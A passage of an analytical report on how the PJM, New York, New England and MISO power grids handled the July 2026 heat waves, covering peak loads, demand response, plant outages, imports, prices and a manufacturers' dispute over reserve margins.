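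Reports that ranked the July 2 peak as PJM's second highest used measured load. *Extreme heat pushed electricity demand to near record levels* (Storrow, 2026) gave the peak as 162 GW. *Heat Wave Drives Near Record Load in PJM* (FactSet, 2026) gave it as 162,648 MW and concluded that PJM had not set a record. Both mentioned that demand response had lowered the figure.

Measured load, which was lower than in 2006, is the better guide to how much power PJM's plants and lines had to carry. The unrestricted peak better reflects how much power customers wanted, which matters when PJM decides how much capacity to buy. It may still be too low, because some factories cut their use in peak hours to save money without joining a program whose cuts PJM adds back.

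The unrestricted peak depends on how much demand response PJM actually got. Dajewski gives about 6,113 MW for July 2 and 5,037 MW for July 3, but these are the reductions that the companies managing the customers expected, averaged from 10 a.m. to 10 p.m. The gap between the two peaks is 5,445 MW, smaller than the July 2 figure, possibly because part of the emergency group was not yet due to act at 5:55 p.m.

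Measured load was about 2,900 MW below the 2006 record, so demand with the cuts added back exceeds that record even if customers made only half of the expected 6,113 MW in cuts.

Later revisions can also lower preliminary figures. After the heat wave of June 2025, *Hot Weather Operations* (Hatch, 2025) gave a preliminary hourly peak of 162,401 MW for June 24. PJM's outlook the following May put that day's peak at about 160,900 MW. The two figures may not have the same basis, but a similar correction of 1,500 MW would still leave the July 2, 2026, peak about 1,100 MW above the old record.

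PJM spokesman Dan Lockwood said on July 10 that PJM estimated it had set a new record but had not confirmed it, according to Micek (2026), writing for S&P Global. Measuring the demand response takes 60 days. Baker listed deadlines for the meter data between August 31 and September 14. PJM does not appear to have announced a confirmed figure since then, so demand on July 2 remains a probable record.

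### Where the margin went

Plant outages accounted for the largest share. They were 18,363 MW at Thursday's peak and reached a maximum of 19,395 MW, or 10.6 percent of the fleet. The seasonal rate of 12,800 MW is the average for the ten highest summer peaks of the past three years, so it already reflects hot days.

Some of the excess may come from reclassification, because maintenance that ran past the June 29 deadline counted as a forced outage. Reclassification can't explain the 3,500 MW rise in outages between Wednesday's peak and Thursday's.

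The extra power came mainly from coal and gas. EPRINC's *First Summer 2026 Heat Wave* (2026), a chart with commentary from an energy research foundation, compares the heat wave with the week before. Coal output rose from 14.3 to 24.2 GW and gas output from 43.6 to 55.0 GW, while solar and wind together stayed at 7.5 GW. About 3.25 GW came from units that exceeded their environmental permit limits under one of the federal orders.

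The grid remained strained after demand peaked because net load kept rising, from 148,990 MW to 153,498 MW. PJM therefore kept demand response in effect until 9 p.m. or later, and the emergency cuts due at 6 and 7 p.m. could still help.

The location of the plants also mattered. Dajewski describes the limits on power flows into the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion areas as reactive, meaning that voltage sets them. When long lines carry a lot of power, the voltage at the receiving end drops, and beyond a certain point it can collapse. An idle plant in Illinois can then do little to help Virginia, so the operator needs more generation near the customers or less demand from them.

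The network in Virginia was strained on July 2. PJM's log lists 28 Post-Contingency Local Load Relief Warnings for that day, which warn that a failure could overload a local line or transformer. Fourteen were for Dominion's area, including several for equipment around Loudoun County, the hub of the data center industry. For all 14, PJM noted that neither generation nor switching was available as a remedy, so it would have had to cut local demand if the failure had happened.

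The problem predated the heat wave. The *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, lists several hours of overloaded 230-kilovolt lines in "Data Center Alley" on May 26.

### Exports and imports

PJM normally sells power to its neighbors, but during the heat wave it cut some of those exports to keep more for itself. The cuts came to about 22,500 megawatt-hours (MWh) of exports without guaranteed access to transmission lines and about 4,000 MWh of firm exports, which had guaranteed access. The total is about as much energy as PJM's customers use in ten minutes at peak load. The cuts affected MISO, among others, and Hanson notes that they made PJM a net importer for a time on July 3 and 4.

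PJM also cut about 12,200 MWh of imports, even though it was short of power, because some of the electricity its neighbors were ready to sell would have worsened an overload on the AP South lines. These lines carry power from the west toward Maryland and Virginia. PJM made the cuts through transmission loading relief, a procedure that cancels power sales when they push too much electricity through a crowded part of the network.

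### Prices

Power bought a day ahead for the peak hours of July 2 cost $479.27 per MWh at the Western Hub, PJM's main trading point. Micek reports that this was the highest price on record for a summer day. A winter storm in January had pushed the same price to $890.01. Real-time prices went above $2,000 during the heat wave, according to EPRINC.

The real-time price averaged $102 per MWh in July, up from $59 a year earlier, according to PJM's *Markets Report* (2026). Shortage pricing applied in 41 five-minute intervals that month, almost three and a half hours in all. PJM adds this penalty to the price when a reserve falls below its requirement. PJM's summary does not give the number of intervals on July 2.

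PJM's prices reflect its pricing rules as well as scarcity. Under "fast start pricing", units that can start quickly can set a market price that includes their start-up costs. Monitoring Analytics, which opposes the rule, calculated that July's average price would have been about $73 without it. The rule added $2.4 billion to the month's energy costs, four times as much as in July 2025. The same method gives an average price of $52 for July 2025, so the rule accounts for only part of the increase in price between the two years.

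### The Ohio manufacturers' argument

Less than a week after the peak, the Ohio Manufacturers' Association published *The Grid Performed, PJM's Crisis Narrative Did Not* (2026), disputing that PJM had been close to a shortage. According to the association's analysis of PJM's operating data, reserves that could respond within 30 minutes averaged about 9,700 MW during the hottest hours of July 2, when PJM required about 3,200 MW. In the tightest hour, reserves were still 55 percent above the requirement.

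The association concludes that customers are paying for a scarcity that PJM helped create. It says PJM keeps new power plants waiting for a grid connection and counts speculative data centers as certain demand. Capacity prices have risen more than tenfold since 2024. The association wants federal regulators and Congress to investigate.

The association represents customers who would gain from lower prices, and some of its members earn money from demand response. It told members in *Five Peak Hours Can Affect What a Plant Pays All Year* that a factory's capacity costs for a whole year can depend on its power use in five peak hours. PJM also has an interest, since it is defending its market rules and its handling of the connection backlog.

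The reserve figures seem sound. Monitoring Analytics found that PJM had no real-time shortage of 30-minute reserve on July 2, although the price of that reserve spiked. PJM's log lists no synchronized reserve event (an emergency call on the fastest reserve) during the heat wave. The association is also right that high prices don't prove a shortage.

But PJM had this surplus only because it had already used emergency measures. In the tightest hour, a reserve 55 percent above the requirement would be roughly 5,000 MW, about 1,800 MW more than PJM needed. Demand response was supplying an estimated 5,445 MW at the peak. The tightest hour was probably close to the peak, and if so, PJM would have had no 30-minute reserve left without demand response. Some of the remaining supply came from plants that were exceeding their permits.

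The association could argue that customers pay for demand response in advance through the capacity market, just as they pay for power plants, and that PJM had counted on it in its summer outlook. On that view, PJM was using a resource on July 2 that it had already bought. This is a fair objection to talk of a crisis, but the 6,500 MW was still not spare. PJM had already called on almost all of its demand response, so the customers providing it could not help again if more plants failed.

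The 3,200 MW requirement is also low for such a day. In the summer of 2025, according to Hatch, the market reserve was 3,000 MW, but PJM's operators planned for 4.51 percent of load plus an allowance for plants at particular risk. At a load of 166 GW, the percentage alone is about 7,500 MW. If PJM used a similar rule in 2026, average reserves in the hottest hours were above that level, but reserves in the tightest hour were well below it.

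PJM had also expected smaller reserves. Monitoring Analytics found that the 30-minute reserve for July 2 only just equaled the requirement in PJM's day-ahead market. Real-time reserves averaged about 21,700 MW over all hours of July, including nights, so even the association's figure of 9,700 MW was less than half the average.

The analysis is also weak because it treats PJM as a single pool. It counts reserves in Ohio or Illinois toward the total, whether or not transmission lines can carry their output to Washington. Monitoring Analytics publishes 30-minute reserves for the whole region but not for its eastern part, where PJM issued its strongest orders. PJM as a whole could have had a surplus while northern Virginia had a serious local problem.

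Dajewski told PJM's operating committee that PJM had used every available generator on July 2 and that its capacity remained a concern, according to Micek. This sounds very different from the association's account, but the two conflict less than they seem to. The operator considers a generator in use even if it is running below full output or standing ready to start, and such a generator also counts as reserve.

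On this evidence, PJM as a whole was not close to rotating outages. It could have lost another large reactor in the tightest hour and still met its 30-minute requirement. It also had options it had not used, including the backup generators and a voltage reduction. But it had little left that it could use without emergency powers, and the area around Washington depended on every important line and transformer staying in service.

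The association's argument is also in tension with itself, because if July 2 showed that the region has power to spare, the plants stuck in the backlog were not needed that evening. The complaint about the backlog is stronger on cost, since more supply would lower prices even in a region with enough reserves. But reserve figures for one hot day can't show how much of the high capacity price is PJM's fault.

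Mark Christie, a Republican former member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, took a view between the two. He told Storrow that PJM had met "a tremendous challenge" and deserved praise. But he also said PJM would come nowhere near meeting demand on a day like July 2 if it had to serve all 70 GW of the data center load that developers want to connect to Dominion's system. Developers may never build much of that load, but even a tenth of it would exceed the demand response PJM had on July 2.

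### How the alerts ended

On Thursday, PJM withdrew the local measures before the regional ones. It lifted the backup generator warning at 8:20 p.m., the Deploy All Resources Action at 8:30 and the Maximum Generation Emergency Action at 8:40. The level 2 emergency ended at 9 p.m., when PJM released the emergency demand response group, and the remaining customers could return to normal use at 9:30. At 9:45, PJM was able to share 136 MW of reserve with New York, where an 816 MW unit at Oswego had failed. The level 1 alert ran until midnight, when Friday's alert began.

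Friday followed the same pattern, but a little earlier. The local emergency ended at 7:50 p.m., level 2 at 8:45 and the last demand response at 9. The level 1 alert expired at midnight, and PJM did not renew it for Saturday, July 4. Thunderstorms were bringing cooler air, and the holiday weekend reduced demand further.

Lesser alerts still covered Saturday, including a Hot Weather Alert and a Low Voltage Alert for the whole region, and a notice that PJM might need demand response around Baltimore and Washington and in Dominion's area. PJM didn't use demand response that day. On Sunday the Hot Weather Alert applied only to the Mid-Atlantic and Dominion, and it expired that night. PJM ended the maintenance recall at 7 a.m. on Monday, July 6, so plant owners could take units offline for repairs again.

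## New York and New England in the Independence Day heat

The heat that strained PJM on July 2 also covered New York and New England, and both regions had thin margins that evening. New York's operator, NYISO, issued a public alert and called on demand response four days in a row. ISO New England went no further than a precautionary alert. Demand in both regions was close to the operators' pre-summer forecasts, and New York's difficulties came mostly from failed power plants and lines.

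### New York's demand

Two weeks after the heat wave, NYISO's vice president of operations reported that load had peaked at 31,097 MW between 6 and 7 p.m. on Thursday, July 2 (Markham, *July 2026 Heatwave*, 2026). That was 481 MW below NYISO's summer forecast of 31,578 MW.

The forecast assumed a statewide high of 92°F, but the high on July 2 was 95.1°F. On Friday, NYISO's index of heat and humidity reached its highest level since July 2011, above what the operator expects in nine summers out of ten.

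Load stayed below the forecast because of demand response, which NYISO estimates at 704 MW in Thursday's peak hour. Without it, load would have been about 31,800 MW, or 223 MW above the forecast. Business closures for the holiday lowered Friday's peak by an estimated 600 MW, but Markham could not tell whether they also lowered Thursday's.

The table compares these days with the peak days of 2025 and 2013. Total demand is the load on the grid plus demand response and the estimated output of customers' solar panels.

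| Day | High (°F) | Peak load on the grid (MW) | Demand response in that hour (MW) | Highest total demand (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2026 | 85.4 | 26,218 | 0 | 28,313 |
| July 1, 2026 | 89.7 | 29,582 | 561 | 32,260 |
| July 2, 2026 | 95.1 | 31,097 | 704 | 34,450 |
| July 3, 2026 | 94.1 | 30,032 | 604 | 33,275 |
| July 4, 2026 | 88.4 | 26,576 | 336 | 29,025 |
| June 24, 2025 | 95.6 | 31,857 | 995 | 34,491 |
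| July 19, 2013 (record) | 92.9 | 33,956 | 773 | 34,829 |

New York's total electricity demand on July 2 was highest between 3 and 4 p.m., three hours before load on the grid peaked. Over those three hours, total demand fell by about 1,400 MW, but output from customers' solar panels fell by 3,000 MW, so load on the grid rose by 1,500 MW.

### The plants and lines that failed

NYISO had little spare capacity to cover failures. Before the summer it counted 34,615 MW of resources, according to Construction Owners' *New York Grid Reliability at Risk Amid Heat Wave*. That left a margin of 417 MW after subtracting the forecast peak and 2,620 MW of operating reserve.

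Even without demand response, the load on July 2 would have fit within that margin with about 190 MW to spare if outages had matched NYISO's assumptions. But outages were higher than assumed in the downstate region, which includes New York City and Long Island, and Markham says this made operating conditions challenging. Some of the equipment was still out of service on July 16.

PJM's operations log records some of the failures because PJM helped cover them. A 524 MW unit at the Bowline plant on the lower Hudson failed on Wednesday evening, a day before the large unit at Oswego. At 6:32 p.m. on Friday, New York lost several generators and imports at the same time.

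Markham also lists three major transmission lines that were out for part of the week.

| Line | Out of service |
|---|---|
| Champlain Hudson Power Express | July 1, 4:50 a.m., to July 2, noon; again from July 4, 8:02 a.m. |
| Knickerbocker–Pleasant Valley | June 30, 7:22 p.m. to midnight; July 1, 1:18 to 5:38 p.m.; July 2, 12:52 a.m. to 1:59 p.m. |
| Gowanus–Goethals | June 24 to July 2, 3 a.m. |

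The Champlain Hudson Power Express mattered most. This new 1,250 MW line brings hydropower from Quebec directly to Astoria, in New York City, avoiding the crowded lines from upstate. It was due to enter commercial service in June but stood idle for much of that month. Hydro-Québec, the utility that supplies it, said it could not yet receive the full value of its contract, according to *By The Thermostat's Red Glare*, an analysis by the electricity data firm Grid Status. Power began to flow on the evening of June 30, but a failure on the Quebec side stopped it within hours.

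The line was back at full output by mid-afternoon on July 2, in time for the peak. Earlier that day, power prices in New York City and on Long Island had passed $1,000 per MWh in some intervals, S&P Global reported. By early afternoon they were around $180. According to Grid Status, the line and increased output from oil-fired plants eased congestion around the city on Thursday and Friday. But on Friday evening, thunderstorms forced NYISO to limit flows on lines that were already overloaded, and the price gap between downstate and upstate exceeded $6,000 per MWh.

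### New York's alert and demand response

On June 29, NYISO expected a peak of 31,730 MW for July 2. Two days later, NYISO (2026) raised the forecast to 32,410 MW and suggested that people turn up their thermostats and put off using large appliances. The new forecast was about 600 MW too high, even after adding back the load cut by demand response.

On Thursday, July 2, NYISO issued an Energy Watch, part of its tiered system of public alerts. It attributed the watch to a decline in operating reserves and said the grid was operating normally, with adequate resources to meet demand. According to Markham, the trigger was NYISO's forecast that reserves would stay below 2,620 MW for more than an hour. NYISO ended the watch the same day, after reserves had returned to standard levels. Storrow dates the watch to Wednesday, but NYISO's notices and Markham's review date it to Thursday.

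NYISO used demand response on more days than it had an alert in force. It called on customers across the state from 4 to 10 p.m. on Wednesday and from 3 to 10 p.m. on Thursday and Friday. On Saturday, July 4, it called only on those in the lower Hudson Valley, New York City and Long Island, from 3 to 10 p.m. Load that day was more than 4,500 MW below Thursday's, but the Champlain Hudson line had failed again in the morning.

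The program was smaller than the year before, when it supplied an estimated 995 MW at the peak. Fewer customers had enrolled, and some had moved to another program. NYISO also called on power plants outside New York that had sold capacity to the state.

NYISO had stronger measures left. According to Oil & Energy's *New York Electric Grid Faces Narrow Reliability Margin Heading Into Summer*, NYISO's emergency procedures could provide up to 3,166 MW in all, including voltage reductions, emergency purchases and the use of some of the reserve itself. NYISO's most extreme case assumes temperatures averaging 98°F over the whole day, far hotter than July 2. The shortfall would then be 3,370 MW, about 200 MW more than the procedures could cover.

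Storrow reported that New York's grid had few problems during the heat. The main exception was in southwest Queens, where the utility Con Edison shut off power to 9,800 customers because of the heat. But NYISO's *Summer and Winter Extremes Present Unique Reliability Challenges* (2026), published in August, calls the heat wave one of the state's hardest reliability tests in years. It warns that operators now use emergency tools more routinely, which leaves them fewer options if conditions get worse.

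The two accounts are compatible, since NYISO restored its reserves within a day but needed several hundred megawatts of demand response on each of four days. NYISO also has a reason to stress the danger, because it is arguing for new power plants and transmission lines.

### New England's two alerts

ISO New England's mildest warning is the Abnormal Conditions Alert, which tells plant and line operators to take precautions. Its *Summer Briefing 2026* (2026) lists two stronger procedures, one for capacity shortages and one for emergencies. The grid operator issued the alert once in June and once in July.

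The June alert came on a day of ordinary demand. According to George (2026), in *System & Market Operations Report*, ISO New England expected a peak of 21,500 MW and a surplus of 65 MW on the morning of June 11. Several generators then failed, and warmer, more humid weather raised the load forecast to 22,150 MW. The operator started two more generators, but the expected surplus was still zero, and it declared the alert at noon. Neighboring grids also delivered less power than planned. Load peaked at only 21,145 MW, and the alert ended at 10 p.m.

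New York's highest load of June, 27,545 MW, came on the same day, according to NYSRC (2026), the state's reliability council. Hot weather often reaches both regions at the same time, which limits how much one can help the other.

ISO New England issued the July alert at 5 p.m. on Wednesday, July 1, for the following evening. Its *Hot weather updates* (2026) attribute the alert to hot, humid weather and expected tight conditions and state, "This is not a system emergency." By Thursday morning, the operator expected "exceptionally tight" conditions. It could meet demand and its reserve requirement but had little surplus for anything unexpected, and the heat in New York and Quebec made imports less certain.

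ISO New England told residents they could help by using less power from 4 to 8 p.m. This was only a suggestion, but before the summer the operator had not expected to need any public conservation.

Load peaked on Thursday, July 2, at 25,351 MW, about 500 MW less than ISO New England had forecast on Tuesday. Its *New England Power System Prepared for Summer Heat* (2026) had forecast a summer peak of 25,228 MW in normal weather and 26,473 MW in hotter weather, with 28,717 MW of resources. At Thursday's peak, those resources left about 3,400 MW to cover both outages and reserve. ISO New England expected a peak of 24,300 MW on Friday and kept the alert in place until 10 p.m. that day.

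The previous summer had been harder for New England's grid. ISO New England's *Grid remains reliable as June heat wave brings highest peak* (2025) reports that load reached 26,024 MW on June 24, 2025, and that the operator had to use its capacity-shortage procedure. In 2026, load was almost 700 MW lower and the region had new supply. Grid Status estimates that about 500 MW of offshore wind was active, and total wind output was 78 percent higher than in the 2025 heat wave. Oil-fired plants produced 42,200 MWh, down from 67,100 MWh.

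### Imports from Quebec and PJM

New England has no direct connection to PJM. *ISO New England Regional Update* (Johnson, 2026) lists nine links from New England to New York, three to Quebec and two to New Brunswick. PJM's shortage could therefore reach New England only through New York, which borders both.

On July 3, PJM warned New York and the Midwest that it might cut exports (McLaughlin, Reuters, 2026). It did cut exports that week, but Dajewski gives only a total for all neighbors, so New York's share is unknown. Markham attributes New York's difficulties to forced outages and does not list lost imports from PJM as a cause. The cuts may have reduced New York's margin, but there is no good evidence that they caused the Energy Watch.

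PJM also helped New York despite its own shortage. Operators in the Northeast share reserves for the first minutes after a large plant or line fails. PJM contributed four times when New York lost supply between July 1 and 4, providing 71 to 183 MW each time. On Friday evening, it provided 100 MW for 18 minutes while PJM itself was in a level 2 emergency. An operator can cut scheduled exports and still help a neighbor through a sudden loss because the help is small and brief.

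Quebec was an important supplier to both regions. Its net flows to New England were about 27 GWh higher over three days than in the 2025 heat wave, according to Grid Status. All of the increase came over the New England Clean Energy Connect, a new line into Maine, while flows on the older Phase II line, which ends near Boston, fell by 45 GWh. Power that arrives in Maine has to travel much farther to the region's largest cities, and the lines from Maine into New Hampshire were congested.

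New York's net imports from Quebec were about 14 GWh lower than in the 2025 heat wave, despite the new Champlain Hudson line. New York exported power from upstate to Quebec in the mornings and imported power in the evenings. When the line is working, this can help New York City because power can in effect bypass the state's own transmission bottlenecks by going through Quebec.

New York still relied on power from its neighbors after the heat wave. For July 21, NYISO forecast a peak of only 23,500 MW, but the in-state plants it had scheduled fell 1,751 MW short of load plus reserve. Net imports of 2,079 MW covered that shortfall and left a margin of 328 MW. The limit on imports over the Champlain Hudson line was still zero, and New York planned to send 867 MW to New England. Operators schedule only the plants they expect to need, so the small margin doesn't mean that a shortage was close.

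### Whether data centers played a part

Neither Markham's review nor ISO New England's notices mention data centers. Comparing days of similar weather, as with PJM, gives a rough test of whether new data centers made a difference.

New York's peak days in 2025 and 2026 had almost the same weather. The highs were half a degree apart, and the index of heat and humidity was 86.8 in 2025 and 86.7 in 2026. Total demand fell slightly, from 34,491 MW to 34,450 MW.

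If the holiday lowered demand on Thursday, July 2, by the same 600 MW as on Friday, total demand would otherwise have been about 560 MW higher than in 2025. But schools were still open on the 2025 peak day, which may have raised that year's figure. Growth from all new uses of electricity, including data centers, was therefore probably no more than several hundred megawatts, compared with 1,250 MW for the Champlain Hudson line alone.

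Heat and equipment failures are enough to explain New York's alert. A few hundred megawatts of new load could still have mattered, because NYISO issues an Energy Watch when forecast reserves fall below a fixed level. The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of older data centers, because they were part of demand in both years.

The case for blaming data centers is even weaker in New England. Load on July 2 was lower than on the peak day of 2025. Grid Status found that demand, even including the part met by customers' solar panels, was below the August 2006 record of 28,130 MW. The June alert followed generator failures, when load was about 4,200 MW below July's peak. In July, the operator cited concerns about the weather and imports. *Electricity use spiked during the July 4th heat wave* (Bouchard, 2026) attributes the rise in Maine to air conditioning.

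ISO New England expects demand to grow. Johnson names electric cars and electric heating as the main causes and describes large loads as still "emerging". The forecast summer peak rises by about 1,600 MW between 2026 and 2035.

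## The Midwest emergency of July 14–17

A second heat wave reached the Midwest in mid-July, and on Wednesday, July 15, MISO declared a level 2 emergency for the northern part of its territory. Demand was lower than MISO's peak the previous summer, but power plants had failed, wind was weak and solar output faded in the evening. MISO covered the shortfall with the largest imports in its history. About a third of the imports came from PJM, which had cut its exports to MISO two weeks earlier.

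### Early July and the record of 2011

MISO forecast that load in the first heat wave could break the record of 127.1 GW as early as the evening of July 1, according to The Star's *US power grids near breaking point*, a Reuters report. Load did not break the record. Energy GPS describes the mid-July peak of 120 GW as approaching the levels of the earlier heat wave, which suggests that load in early July peaked somewhat above 120 GW.

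MISO had overestimated peak demand before. During a heat wave some years ago, it projected peaks of 127,265 MW for one day and 130,107 MW for the next, ThePrint reported. Either would have been a record, but demand reached neither level.

MISO set its record on July 20, 2011, according to DeWitt Daily News' *MISO Reports High Power Usage Sunday Afternoon*, which draws on MISO's website. ThePrint also puts the record in July 2011. Micek (2026), in an S&P Global report of July 27, dates it to July 20, 2022, but that can't be right, because *MISO At A Glance*, a federal fact sheet that a library archived in January 2017, already lists a summer peak of 127,125 MW.

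*IMM Quarterly Report Summer 2011* (Patton, 2011), a review by MISO's independent market monitor, gives a lower peak for July 20, 2011, of just under 104 GW. Both figures can be correct, because the higher one appears to add that day's demand in MISO's South region, which includes much of Arkansas, Louisiana and Mississippi and did not join until December 2013.

If so, MISO's present territory used about 7 GW more at its peak in 2011 than on July 15, 2026. The summer 2025 peak was also higher, at 121 GW, according to MISO's *Missouri Public Service Commission Quarterly Update* (2026). New data centers therefore had not pushed MISO's total demand to a new high, though they may still have reduced the margin if other demand fell.

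Most of MISO's data center growth is still to come. In 2026, its fast-track reviews of transmission projects covered 26.4 GW of new large loads that utilities plan to connect, up from 9.7 GW in 2025 and 0.9 GW in 2023. Much of that demand did not yet exist in July.

### How MISO reached Step 2

Midwestern cities spent several days in the 90s in mid-July, and MISO's load passed 117 GW early in the week. MISO's *Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (IURC) Summer Reliability Forum* (2026), a presentation from May, had projected normal or below-normal temperatures in the North and Central regions and above-normal temperatures in the South.

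On Wednesday morning, MISO notified its members of a Maximum Generation Event Step 1, the equivalent of level 1, from 2 to 11 p.m. Central time. NMPP Energy passed on an updated version at 10:15 a.m. The event covered the North and Central regions but not the South. The covered area stretches from the Dakotas to Michigan and south into Missouri and Kentucky.

MISO cited forced outages, above-normal temperatures and load above the forecast, but gave no figures for them. Operators can prepare for heat several days ahead by postponing repairs and starting slow plants early. If a plant fails or the forecast proves wrong on the day, they can rely only on plants that start quickly, imports and cuts to customers' electricity use.

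Heat may have caused some of the outages. Goggin (2026), in *MISO Shows Value of Interregional Transmission with Record Imports during Heat Wave*, found that four Midwestern nuclear units, two in MISO and two in PJM, were running below full capacity the next morning. Goggin suggested that their cooling water may have been too warm or too scarce, but had no confirmation of this.

By 4 p.m., MISO had moved to Step 2 (level 2) for the same two regions. Shiner reported an announcement from Columbia, Missouri, that it was due to last until 8 p.m.

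The table, based on MISO's August update, shows what each stage makes possible.

| Stage | When MISO declares it | Main measures it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum Generation Warning | It forecasts a shortage of reserve | Start plants kept for emergencies; cut exports without firm transmission rights |
| Step 1 (level 1) | Ordinary plants can't cover the reserve requirement | Run plants above their normal maximum output |
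| Step 2 (level 2) | It can't meet demand without customer cuts or extra supply | Call on demand response; buy emergency power; use part of the reserve; have utilities appeal to the public |
| Step 3 (level 3) | It can't keep its minimum contingency reserve | Order rotating outages |

MISO's July 2026 Step 1 declaration came slightly later in its emergency sequence than Step 1 did in earlier summers. Until June 2026, MISO had to declare Step 1 before it could start its emergency-only plants. It did so on June 23, 2025, according to Potomac Economics' *IMM Quarterly Report Summer 2025* (2025). MISO can now start those plants at the warning stage, so it may already be using them when it declares Step 1.

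The shift manager in MISO's control room chooses which measures to use at each step, so a Step 2 declaration does not show how much demand response MISO called. MISO did not go to Step 3 or order rotating outages, so Energy GPS exaggerates when it writes that MISO used every tool available on the tightest nights.

### The evening shortage

Load peaked at 120 GW, but another part of the day was harder to supply. Solar was producing about 16 GW at the peak, according to Goggin. The high-pressure systems that cause heat waves usually bring clear skies, which help solar, but they tend to bring light winds too.

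Wind output at times fell below 4 GW in the evening. If it was also about 4 GW when demand peaked, MISO needed roughly 100 GW from other sources at that point. Net load later rose above 109 GW on the tightest day, probably July 15. Other plants and imports therefore had to supply about 9 GW more than the estimate for the peak, even though total demand was lower.

The capacity offered in MISO's summer auction was a poor guide to what MISO could use in the Midwest that evening. Power plants and other resources had offered 142.6 GW, 4.8 GW more than the year before, which seemed to be more than MISO needed. The ratings used in this total already allow for each resource's typical outages.

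Much of the capacity, 39.5 GW, was in the South, but MISO can send only a limited amount of power north. Potomac Economics found that this limit trapped more than 4 GW of generation in the South during the emergency of June 23, 2025. In the auction for summer 2026, MISO counted on 1.9 GW from the South for the rest of its territory.

The North and Central regions had little surplus of their own. Resources there offered 103.1 GW, only 2 GW more than the 101.1 GW needed to meet MISO's basic reliability target, which includes a reserve for bad days. Part of the 103.1 GW came from customers and small generators that MISO can call on only in an emergency, so MISO had to declare Step 2 to use some of the capacity it had already paid for.

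Cuts in customers' power use and emergency plants are also less dependable than their ratings imply. In June 2025, MISO called on 565 MW of emergency resources in the Midwest, but only about 250 MW (45 percent) performed. Potomac Economics wanted penalties for the resources that failed to deliver. This shortfall was small compared with the July 2026 shortage, but it helps explain why MISO relied so heavily on its neighbors.

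### Record imports

MISO's net imports averaged 17,149 MW between 8 and 9 p.m. Central time on July 15 and reached 17,873 MW for five minutes shortly before 8:30. Goggin took the figures from the US Energy Information Administration. The hourly average was more than 4,300 MW above the previous record, set during a severe cold spell in January 2019.

Imports on this scale covered about a sixth of net load. MISO increased them over the day as solar output fell, so they helped replace solar power in the evening, as batteries do in Texas and California.

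MISO could probably have managed if it had lost only PJM's share of its imports, which Hanson put at a steady 6 GW during the heat wave. In 2022, MISO counted on more than 9 GW of resources available only in an emergency, so it might have replaced the 6 GW if it had not already used most of those resources. It had no comparable substitute for all 17 GW of imports. Its ordinary plants were already running or held in reserve, so losing every import would almost certainly have meant rotating outages.

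High prices attracted the imports, because a company with spare power in a cooler region could earn far more by selling it to MISO than by selling it locally. MISO's day-ahead price for the evening peak hour settled between $800 and $900 per MWh, and real-time prices went even higher in the afternoon and evening.

Emergency rules kept those prices up. Starting an extra plant or paying a factory to use less power normally pushes the market price down. During an emergency, a lower price would discourage imports when MISO most needs them. MISO therefore sets a minimum price for emergency resources, which is higher at Step 2 than at Step 1. It applied the first of these minimums on July 15.

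Potomac Economics considered these rules critical for keeping imports during the June 2025 heat wave, when MISO's final energy prices were 2.5 times as high as those it had first calculated. But customers pay the higher price for much more than the emergency supply.

Goggin concludes that the country needs more transmission lines between regions. He works for Grid Strategies, a consulting firm that has long argued for them, but the July 15 figures support his conclusion. The same plants in Illinois or Ohio can serve PJM's customers on one day and MISO's on another. Without strong links between the regions, each would need more plants of its own.

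The first heat wave of July shows a limit of the argument, because transmission lines help only if the grid at the other end has power to spare. Goggin himself notes that heat waves usually cover a larger area than cold spells. On June 24, 2025, when seven other grid areas were under level 1 alerts, MISO issued a Maximum Generation Warning so that it could cut its own exports.

### Why PJM could export this time

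In early July, MISO could not count on power from PJM. S&P Global reported that at 1:50 p.m. on July 2, PJM was scheduled to send MISO 1.134 GW, but 1.352 GW was flowing from MISO to PJM. Scheduled and actual flows often differ because electricity spreads over every available line instead of taking the scheduled path.

PJM had a larger margin two weeks later. Its preliminary peak was 159,021 MW, in the hour from 5 to 6 p.m. on July 15 (Dajewski, 2026, *July Hot Weather Operations*).

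| PJM | July 2 | July 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured peak load (GW) | 162.7 | 159.0 |
| Demand response at the peak (GW, estimated) | 5.4 | 0 |
| Peak before customer cuts (GW) | 168.2 | 159.0 |
| Highest outages during the heat wave (GW) | 19.4 | 17.7 |
| Highest alert level | 2 | 1 |

PJM's demand before customer cuts was about 9 GW lower than on July 2, so it could export 6 GW to MISO and still need about 3 GW less power than on that day. It could also leave its demand response unused, keeping several more gigawatts available if needed.

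Cooler weather explains most of the difference. The demand-weighted average high across PJM reached 93°F in the mid-July heat wave, and the temperature-humidity index was in the low 80s, compared with 85 on July 2. Plant outages were also lower than in early July, but this helped less because they were still nearly 5 GW above the seasonal rate of 12.8 GW. Dajewski lists them among the week's problems.

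Timing also helped, because MISO's imports peaked between 9 and 10 p.m. Eastern time, more than three hours after PJM's load. PJM had also lost its solar output by then, but its customers were using less power. On July 2, PJM's net load had kept rising after its load peaked, so it had little power to spare that evening.

PJM's transmission problems mattered less for these exports because power for MISO can leave from PJM's western plants without using the crowded lines toward Virginia. On July 15, *Largest US electric grid ramps up warnings amid hot temperatures* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported congestion around northern Virginia's data centers. Spot prices rose from around $30 per MWh early in the day to more than $300 at about noon.

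PJM also drew on 23 generating units that normally have to limit their running hours but ran beyond their environmental permit limits under a federal order of July 14. Their combined capacity was about 5.5 GW, nearly as large as PJM's exports to MISO, although some would have been running without the order.

PJM may have less power to export in future summers. On July 14, it announced that its latest capacity auction had fallen about 7 GW short of its reserve target. Claire Lang-Ree of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, blamed the shortfall on data center demand growing faster than supply. The auction covered a later year, so it did not affect supply on July 15. But if the shortfall persists, data centers in Virginia could use power that MISO would otherwise import, worsening an emergency in Missouri.

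### PJM's alerts

PJM prepared for the second heat wave much as it had for the first but needed fewer measures. On Saturday, July 11, it issued a Hot Weather Alert for Tuesday through Friday. At 3:26 p.m. on Tuesday, July 14, it issued a Maximum Generation Alert and declared level 1 for Wednesday. At 4:25 p.m. on Wednesday, it did the same for Thursday.

PJM also issued low-voltage alerts for both days and warned line owners that it might need to repeat the voltage measure from July 2, but it didn't have to. PJM logged no demand response calls, local generation emergencies or backup generator warnings for the week. Dajewski counts 19 local load relief warnings for the whole heat wave, compared with 28 on July 2 alone.

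MISO was therefore relying on power from PJM, which was itself under a level 1 alert. PJM kept the exports going but could have cut at least some of them if several of its own plants had failed.

### The effect of wildfire smoke

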